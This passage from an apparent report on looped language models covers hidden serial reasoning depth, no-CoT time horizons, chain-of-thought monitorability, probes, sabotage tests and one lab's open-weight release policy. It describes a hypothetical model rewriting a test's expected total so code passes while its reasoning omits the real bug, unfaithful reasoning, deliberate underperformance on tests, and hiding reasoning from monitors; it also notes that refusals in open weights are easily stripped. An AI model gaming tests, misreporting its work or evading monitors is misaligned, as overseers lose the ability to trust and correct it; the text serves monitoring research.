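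*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relays this argument with the example that monitoring a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder in principle than monitoring a 64-layer model that runs once. The post speculates that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what the layers can compute.

The limit comes from how attention works. When an ordinary model processes a new token, layer 7 can read what layer 7 stored for earlier tokens, but not what layer 20 computed about them. A result from layer 20 can get back to layer 7 only if the model turns it into a written token. Any chain of dependent steps longer than the model's depth must therefore pass through the text.

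Other designs remove this limit. Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, proposes a model that carries its final list of numbers from each token into the processing of the next. If the part that does this has *L* layers, the hidden chain after *t* tokens is:

hidden depth = *t* × *L*

With this design, a 24-layer model performs 24,000 layer computations in a row over 1,000 tokens, and none of the results has to appear in words. The amount of computation per token stays the same, so the design could be affordable to run. Zhang writes that no gain in reasoning has been established yet.

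Inkling 2 Mini may not stay within its limit of 48, depending on how its key-value cache works. If each pass has its own cache, the first pass can read only first-pass results from earlier tokens, and the limit holds. If all three passes share a cache of third-pass results, the first pass for a new token can read the previous token's third-pass results with no written word in between, and the limit doesn't hold.

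In that arrangement, each new token could add two passes, or 24 layer computations, to the hidden chain. A thousand tokens of harmless-looking text could carry a chain as long as the one in Zhang's design. The model would have to learn to use this route, and it probably wouldn't if the passes had separate caches during training. Still, it would be safer to check the cache before relying on the limit. Similarly, Pachocki's statement about Astra doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole piece of text.

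Researchers also disagree about how low the limit has to be. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a model relies mainly on text as long as it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without producing something readable. By Roger's count, GPT-3 performs about 400 operations per token, or roughly four per layer. At that rate, the Mini performs about 200 per token. Its looped layers would have to run about 2,000 times to reach his limit.

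Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind are far too generous. Irving asked experts in circuit complexity, the mathematics of what a computation of a given depth can achieve, and they agreed that a limit on depth helps only if it is "*very low*". Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". Both positions are about what a model could do in principle, but researchers can measure what a particular model can do within its depth.

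### Measuring what a model can do without writing

A model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues report the most thorough measurements so far in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which extends earlier work by Greenblatt. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and tool use.

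The researchers used instructions and output format restrictions to make each model answer immediately. To measure how long each task takes a person, they used recorded human times for some task sets and ran small trials for others, in which people had a calculator, paper and a pencil. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, after showing it examples of human times.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has this form:

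chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half for any *k*. With a horizon of 37 seconds and *k* = 1, a model would succeed at 75 per cent of 12-second tasks and 25 per cent of 111-second tasks. A model will therefore sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon.

Thinking Machines Lab reports a horizon of 16 seconds for the variable-loop model with one pass and 37 seconds with three. The weights were the same, so the extra passes caused the increase. This is direct evidence for the third step of the argument, that looping lets a model do more before it has to write.

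| Model | Layer computations per token | No-CoT time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-loop model, 1 pass | 24 | 16 seconds |
| Variable-loop model, 3 passes | 48 | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | Not public | About 3 minutes |

Going from a horizon of 16 seconds to 37 is a big step for a change that adds no weights. Ward and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019. At that rate, the same increase takes about 15 months, though anything from seven months to a little over two years would fit their data.

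But 37 seconds is only about a fifth of the horizon of GPT-5.5, a much larger model that presumably isn't looped, since The Information reported looping as a new technique in Astra. On the same trend, the best models passed a 37-second horizon more than two years before GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because a horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose, but the wide gap suggests that a model's size and training influence its silent reasoning much more than two extra passes do.

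The increase from 16 seconds may also overstate what looping adds, as the one-pass benchmark scores do, because an ordinary 24-layer model might have had a horizon of 20 or 25 seconds. This doesn't affect the 37-second figure.

Another comparison suggests that repeating a layer helps less than adding a new one. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* estimates, with little confidence, that a model in the horizon research needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. At that rate, going from 24 layers to 48 would raise the horizon about sixfold, from 16 seconds to about 100. Looping the variable-loop model also doubled its layer computations, but raised its horizon only 2.3 times. However, models with more layers usually have more weights and more training too.

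Tasks that fit into 37 seconds are small, such as following a variable through a few lines of code. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term planning. The variable-loop model falls well short of three minutes, but a simple choice like altering the expected total in the order test needs very little planning.

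All of these horizons are lower limits. A reasoning model may do badly when testers forbid it to write out its reasoning, because the situation is unfamiliar. A model could also hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which would let it do more than a no-CoT test measures. Ward and colleagues stress that they measured what models could do silently, not whether models were hiding anything.

### What Astra can answer without reasoning aloud

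Subramani cites early indications that Astra's horizon is about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. The horizon had been doubling only once a year, so Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test questions.

To rule that out, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, telling the models to answer immediately. OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens in any of the runs. Many of the prompts require a chain of facts. One group starts with a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani made the city harder and harder to identify.

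| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct (%) | Sol correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani estimates that Astra can link four or five facts without writing out the steps, and Sol two or three. Both models eventually fail as the chain gets longer, as we would expect if each link uses some of a limited depth.

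Subramani suspects that looping is part of the reason. A looped model gets several chances to recall a fact, because each pass goes through the same stored knowledge again. If an ordinary model stores an airport's name in layer 10 but identifies the city only in layer 30, it can't use layer 10 again before it writes the next token. Each pass of a looped model also gives the next pass more information than a written token can carry. If this explanation is right, a looped model can do more hidden reasoning than its depth suggests, and Pachocki's factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds.

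OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain how the model could do more steps silently. The experiment can't show whether looping is the cause, because Astra and Sol differ in much more than looping, and OpenAI hasn't published either model's design.

The variable-loop model would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher could ask it the same kind of question with one, three and five passes while keeping the weights fixed. The questions would have to use well-known facts, because a model with 26.4 billion parameters may not have learned the name of Belgrade's airport. If the model could link longer chains of facts with each added pass, Subramani's explanation would look much stronger.

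### Adding passes after training

On the lab's test of serial reasoning, the variable-loop model kept improving up to ten passes, twice the maximum used in training. Ten passes require 132 layer computations per token, compared with 48 for three passes.

This is relevant to Greenblatt's question about running a finished model with more depth. An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers and must be retrained to add more. The owner of the variable-loop model can run it at twice its largest training depth by changing a setting, and the extra depth helps on this test. A company could therefore train and test a looped model with a few passes, publish reassuring results, and later run it with many more. Safety results for such a model apply only to the number of passes used in the tests.

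The number of passes has much less effect on practical work. The variable-loop model's coding scores hardly changed between three passes and five, so a company would gain little from paying for ten. The serial test may favour extra passes because almost all of its steps depend on earlier ones. Inkling 2 Mini, which always makes three passes, might not benefit in the same way.

Looping can go much further on narrow problems. InfiLoop, the Sudoku model from Li and colleagues, kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. A result on Sudoku isn't evidence that a language model could reason silently for that long, but it removes one possible obstacle, the tendency of results to get worse when a loop runs for too long.

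Looped language models have so far used fewer loops as they have grown, according to an AI-written research summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training, Ouro used four, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, used two. Inkling 2 Mini is larger than Loopie but uses three. One reason for the trend is that developers have usually found that extra parameters improve a model more than extra loops do for the same amount of computation.

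On this evidence, labs seem unlikely to race towards hundreds of passes soon. The post's author still considers looped models more worrying than ordinary ones in the long run, because a lab can do nearly all the training with a few loops and add more at the end. Training an ordinary model of the same depth would be slow and expensive from the start.

### Shorter reasoning that people can still read

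Thinking Machines Lab found that the variable-loop model's chain of thought grew shorter with more passes but "stayed legible throughout", meaning that a reader could still follow the words. This rules out one bad outcome, in which a looped model drifts into private shorthand or gibberish.

Legible reasoning can still be incomplete. With one pass, the model repairing the order function might write that the test expects 20 but the code returns 25, and that the discount might be missing or the test might be out of date. With three passes, it might write only that the test is out of date and needs a new total. Both versions are clear English, but the shorter one doesn't mention the missing discount, so an overseer is less likely to notice that the model considered a real bug and then ignored it.

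Reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it gives reasons other than the ones that produced the answer. The model might have copied the new total from a comment in the file and then written a calculation that leads to the same number. A legibility test wouldn't detect this, because the invented calculation reads as well as a real one.

The shorter chain of thought has two possible causes, with opposite implications for monitoring. The extra passes may help the model avoid mistakes and repeated checks, so it leaves out only unnecessary text. Or the model may now do reasoning in its layers that it used to write out. Both probably happen, and the length alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

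Research on other models gives some reason for concern. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference version of the OpenAI study, reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. That finding comes mostly from letting models reason for longer, which adds written steps without removing any from the computation inside the layers. A looped model's shorter reasoning may therefore not be harder to monitor by the same amount, but it would be surprising if it were no harder at all.

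Researchers could test this with a method proposed in the same study, which is to change one thing in the input and check whether the chain of thought reveals its influence. For example, they could put a comment with a wrong total into the order file, run the variable-loop model with one, three and five passes, and examine only the runs in which the model used the wrong total. If the chain of thought mentioned the comment in 80 per cent of those runs with one pass but 50 per cent with three, looping would have made the model harder to monitor, even if its writing was still easy to read.

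Inkling 2 Mini still writes more for an average task than many novels contain, as measured by Artificial Analysis. Few people would read that much, so another model would usually search the text for signs of trouble. The length also depends heavily on training, as Caveman's modified version shows, and anyone who fine-tunes the open weights could cut it further. An organisation that wants to monitor the model should therefore be careful about fine-tuning it for brevity.

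### The flat result on sabotage

The lab also tested the variable-loop model for agentic sabotage, meaning harmful actions an agent takes against the interests of the people it works for. The scores "didn't trend higher" as the number of passes rose.

This result is mildly reassuring because the extra passes made the model much more capable, especially at long programming tasks. If greater ability and more hidden reasoning led directly to more sabotage, the extra passes should have increased it at least slightly.

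But a flat trend could mean either that the model has no inclination towards sabotage or that it is too weak to succeed at any number of passes. If it is too weak, the same tests could give a very different result for a stronger model. The variable-loop model's silent reasoning covers tasks of about half a minute, and the early estimate for Astra is about 60 times as long. A test on the smaller model can't reveal much about behaviour that needs several minutes of hidden planning.

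Subramani guesses that a model would need to link no more than about three facts to deliberately underperform on a test, but many more to hide this from a determined tester. If that is roughly right, the risks from hidden reasoning would grow in stages as models improve, and a small model might pose only the simplest of them.

### Reading the passes directly

If looping moves some reasoning out of the text, overseers could try to read that reasoning inside the model. A looped model gives them an unusual way to do this, because they could record its prediction after each pass and look at the tokens where the prediction changes. In the order function, the model might predict `discount` after the asterisk on the first pass and `quantity` on the third.

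This should work best with the variable-loop model, which was trained to give usable predictions at several depths. It would also save effort, because most tokens are easy and their predictions probably don't change. But a changed prediction is much less informative than a sentence of reasoning, because it shows that the later passes replaced `discount` with `quantity` without showing why.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple detector that looks for a particular pattern in the list of numbers. Fatima shows in *When Depth Adds Nothing* how easily a probe can mislead. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop identified the leak cases perfectly, so they appeared to be detecting what the model had noticed.

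However, Fatima had planned two checks in advance. Probes on the model from before the reinforcement learning were also perfect, and so were probes given only the input, before any loop had run. The probes had detected the leak in the input, and the loops had added nothing to what they could detect. The model was tiny and the leak was obvious, so probes may be more informative about subtler behaviour in a larger model. Anyone who probes the variable-loop model should run the same checks before concluding that the probes reveal its hidden reasoning.

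Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, including for internal prototypes that are nearly as capable as the best models. One of the measures is opaque serial depth, which it uses as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. The only public figure for GPT-6 Astra is Pachocki's factor of two. Because Inkling 2 Mini and the variable-loop model have open weights, outsiders can work out their depth from the downloaded files and check how the software handles the cache.

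The no-CoT horizon is just as easy to check. Ward and colleagues keep their tasks private so that developers don't train on them, but they share them on request, and the tests need little computing. Running them on the variable-loop model would make its horizon comparable with GPT-5.5's. It would also show whether the gain from 16 to 37 seconds continues at five and ten passes or levels off after three, as the coding scores do.

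## The licence, the safety tests and the decision to publish the weights

Outsiders can run these tests because Thinking Machines Lab published the weights, and the licence lets them do much more than testing.

### What the licence covers

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change, copy and sell Inkling 2 Mini without paying the lab or asking permission. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own code can build the result into a product, charge for it and keep the new weights private. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, and the lab can't revoke it for anyone who follows its terms.

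The licence has few conditions. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers any of the lab's patents that the model would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that protection. It doesn't grant rights to the lab's name. The publisher of an independent mirror of the first Inkling, which has the same licence, uses the name only to identify the source and disclaims any link with the lab.

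Other developers soon used these rights. Unsloth also published its compressed copies of the Mini under Apache 2.0. About two weeks after the model came out, a developer called harness-hub published a LoRA adapter that suits the Mini to a program called Hermes Agent (Local Model Watch, *「Inkling-2-Mini-hermes-adapted」VLMモデル*, 2026).

The licence applies only to what the lab published, which doesn't include the training data, so users can change the weights but can't repeat the training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* gives little detail about the data. Its section on synthetic data is one sentence, in which the lab confirms that it generates and uses such data. Willison quotes another passage, in which the lab acknowledges that the datasets may include content protected by intellectual property rights. Apache 2.0 comes without a warranty, so a business that uses the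 model can't expect the lab to pay if a rights holder sues.

European law also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to summarise their training content. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) does this for the first Inkling. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scored the summary five days after the model's release. It gave the document 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gave the section of general information only 46 for clarity. A high score means that Thinking Machines Lab filled in the form well, not that anyone can inspect the data.

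The variable-loop research model may have a narrower licence than the Mini. Local Model Watch says it did not run some measurements on a copy of the research model because of the licence, and Apache 2.0 would have allowed them. The site carries advertising, so a ban on commercial use could explain this, but so could a missing or unclear licence. A company should read the research model's own terms before building on it.

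### The "safe path to open weights"

Thinking Machines Lab set out its release policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, after publishing the two July models. The decision depends on both the model and the conditions into which it is released. The lab asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. It also asks whether defenders are ready, for example whether organisations can patch their systems before attackers use a new model against them.

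Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but wider access also helps attackers. The lab's answer is to widen access in stages:

1. Selected defenders use the model on the lab's servers and look for weaknesses that it could exploit.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it there, to build tools that detect or block attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internals.
4. The public uses it while the lab monitors for misuse.
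5. The lab publishes the weights.

The order of the stages can vary, and a model doesn't automatically reach the last one. The lab says it will "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A model it holds back can become safe to publish later if defences improve.

Tinker makes the middle stages possible. Customers can retrain a model there without receiving the original weights, and the lab can monitor how they use it and cut off anyone who abuses it. This gives customers more power to misuse the model than an ordinary chat service would, but less than a download. The arrangement also benefits the lab commercially, because customers who want the model early have to pay for Tinker.

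The policy has no threshold for moving to the next stage, no measure of whether defenders are ready and no list of findings that would stop a release. The lab plans to publish a more detailed framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions. Until it does, outsiders can see which stages a model went through but can't judge whether the lab should have held it back.

Axios notes that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI staged that earlier release over the following nine months, publishing larger and larger versions and ending with the full model.

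### Two weeks for one model and none for the next

The lab has published all four of its models, with different delays.

| Model | First announced or available | Weights public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July | None |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July (preview) | 30 July | 15 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | By 24 November | At most 19 days |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 20 November | None |

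Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced the release of Inkling-Small's weights, which followed further testing after the model's preview. Inkling 2 Small is the clearest example of this policy of testing before release. The lab planned to publish its weights the week after the model appeared on Tinker, once outside testers had finished safety testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The weights were out by 24 November, because by then owners of home machines had measured the model's speed.

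This was a shortened version of the staged path. Anyone could try Inkling 2 Small on Tinker from the first day, before the outside testing was complete, so defenders had no private head start. Some people had unknowingly used early versions before then, because the lab had put them on OpenCode, a programming tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha to see how well they did real coding work. The lab named the week of the release before the testers had finished. It evidently expected them to find nothing serious, although it could have delayed releasing the weights if they had.

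Thinking Machines Lab skipped the closed stage for Inkling 2 Mini and released the weights on the day it announced the model, probably because the Mini is much weaker than Inkling 2 Small. If the larger model's weights were already public, withholding the Mini's for two weeks would have protected very little.

But the lab's policy covers both a model's strength and whether it makes harmful abilities easier to use. On the second measure, the Mini is the biggest change of the four, because it runs offline on a laptop, while Inkling 2 Small is too large for almost any home computer. The looped design was also new to the lab. A short period on Tinker would have caused a small delay but shown how people tried to misuse a looped model.

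### What the lab tested

According to TrustList, the Mini's model card reports safety tests that the lab ran itself. TrustList doesn't reproduce the results. The lab also tested the variable-loop model for sabotage and found no upward trend with more passes.

Thinking Machines Lab gives a fuller account of how it tested Inkling and Inkling-Small. One of the three parts of its internal tests measured what the models knew about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents.

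The third part paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. For example, a question about breaking into a neighbour's shed might be paired with one about opening the lock on the user's own. The harmless prompts are needed because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones. The lab found its models in line with other open-weight models in all three parts.

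Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the lab's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of self-harm |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model can tell that it is in a test |

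The lab says none of the testers found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where they tested Inkling's safeguards, they didn't find them meaningfully weaker than those of such models. Both findings compare Inkling with other models, so they don't show that it is safe in an absolute sense.

The most relevant test for an open-weight model was the lab's attempt to undo its own safety training. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. Without their refusals, the models still did no better than existing open-weight models. The lab could therefore argue for release without assuming that users would leave the refusals in place. However, the test covered only what the models could already do, and a determined group could make them more capable by training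 them on specialist material.

These results support the July releases better than they support the Mini. The Mini is more capable than Inkling-Small, so a finding that the older model couldn't help with some dangerous task may not hold for the newer one. The Mini's own tests matter more, particularly the results with its refusals removed.

### Why publishing is risky

A lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it or switch the model off. If the weights are open, the lab can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Deleting the Mini from the lab's page would leave in place Unsloth's copies and the copies users had already downloaded. Apache 2.0 would still allow those users to share the model.

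Safeguards inside the weights are also easy to remove. According to the lab's summary of the research, refusals are shallow because much of the behaviour depends on the first few words of a reply. People with the weights can suppress them without retraining the whole model, so the lab concludes that refusals can't count as a lasting safeguard. Within days of the Mini's release, at least one user was running a copy with its refusals suppressed.

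A more durable approach would be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Much of a model's knowledge of biology comes from particular documents, so a developer could delete the most dangerous ones before training. The lab cites early work in which this kind of filtering lowered scores on harmful tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. It treats the idea as an open research question, because a capable model might work out what the filter removed. The Mini could also search for the missing information when it is online.

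Other safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. On its page for the first Inkling, Nvidia advises developers to add content filters, usage limits, monitoring and human oversight for high-stakes work. A bank might do all of this, but a person running the Mini at home is the developer, operator and user. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install a filter.

### Why publish anyway

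The strongest argument for publishing the Mini is that it gives attackers little they didn't already have. Better open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were already available when it came out, and the best closed models are far ahead. Few serious attackers would choose a weaker model just to run it on a laptop when they could rent a server and run a stronger one. The Mini would appeal more to an attacker who needs to work offline or leave no record with a hosting company.

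This argument gets weaker each time a lab uses it, because every release raises the level of risk that the next lab can call existing. A series of small steps could add up to a large increase in danger even if no single release seems to matter. The argument holds fairly well for the Mini, but it would not justify publishing a model that led the field. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

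Open weights also help safety research. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying models whose weights they could change, and they can study looping the same way with the variable-loop model. Vetted access could support some of this work without a public download, but the lab would then choose who studied its models and could turn away a critic or a student with no credentials.

Publishing the weights gives users privacy and lets them change a model whose built-in assumptions don't suit them. It also helps defenders, since a company can search its private code for security flaws without sending the code to anyone. It is uncertain whether models like this help attackers or defenders more. A defender has to find a flaw and get every affected system patched, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

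Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for tiered release conditions that are stricter for more advanced models, with some weights in future available only to verified users. This is close to the lab's policy but gives outsiders a larger role. Agencies that deal with threats such as cyberattacks would share intelligence with AI safety institutes, which would use it to evaluate models. Under the lab's policy, Thinking Machines both profits from a release and decides whether the evidence supports it. This matters little for a model of the Mini's strength but would matter a great deal for a much stronger one.

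### American open models and Chinese ones

When the first Inkling came out, Willison welcomed it as another American contender alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4, and thought it looked competitive with the open models from China. Four months later, Inkling 2 Small, the larger second-generation model, came close to the best Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab compared it with four other models on six tests of coding and automated research. A Chinese model came first on all six: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four, Kimi K3 on one and GLM-5.3-Flash on one. Inkling 2 Small came second on four, and beat Meta's Muse Spark Open, the other American model, on all five tests for which the lab had both scores.

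The Mini makes more difference among models that fit on a laptop or a small desktop. Its only equal in the lab's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, is Chinese. Before the Mini's release, an organisation that wanted a strong small model but wouldn't use a Chinese one had to accept a large drop in quality.

A downloaded model doesn't send data to its maker, whichever country it comes from, so avoiding Chinese models is often less necessary than it sounds. A better reason to care about origin is that every model carries assumptions from its training. A buyer may prefer those of one country's developers, or may have rules that require a model from that country.

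Even then, the first Inkling is not purely American. Its Mixture-of-Experts design comes from DeepSeek V3, according to *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026). The lab used the data from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 only after the main training, in an initial round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so Kimi's text probably influenced how the model answers more than its knowledge.

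Some of Kimi's influence may have reached the Mini through the larger internal Inkling model that the lab used to retrain it after pruning. This could have happened only if the internal model also started from Kimi's text, or from an earlier Inkling that did. A buyer with a strict rule against Chinese training data would need to ask the lab, because the answer can't be determined from the licence or the weights.
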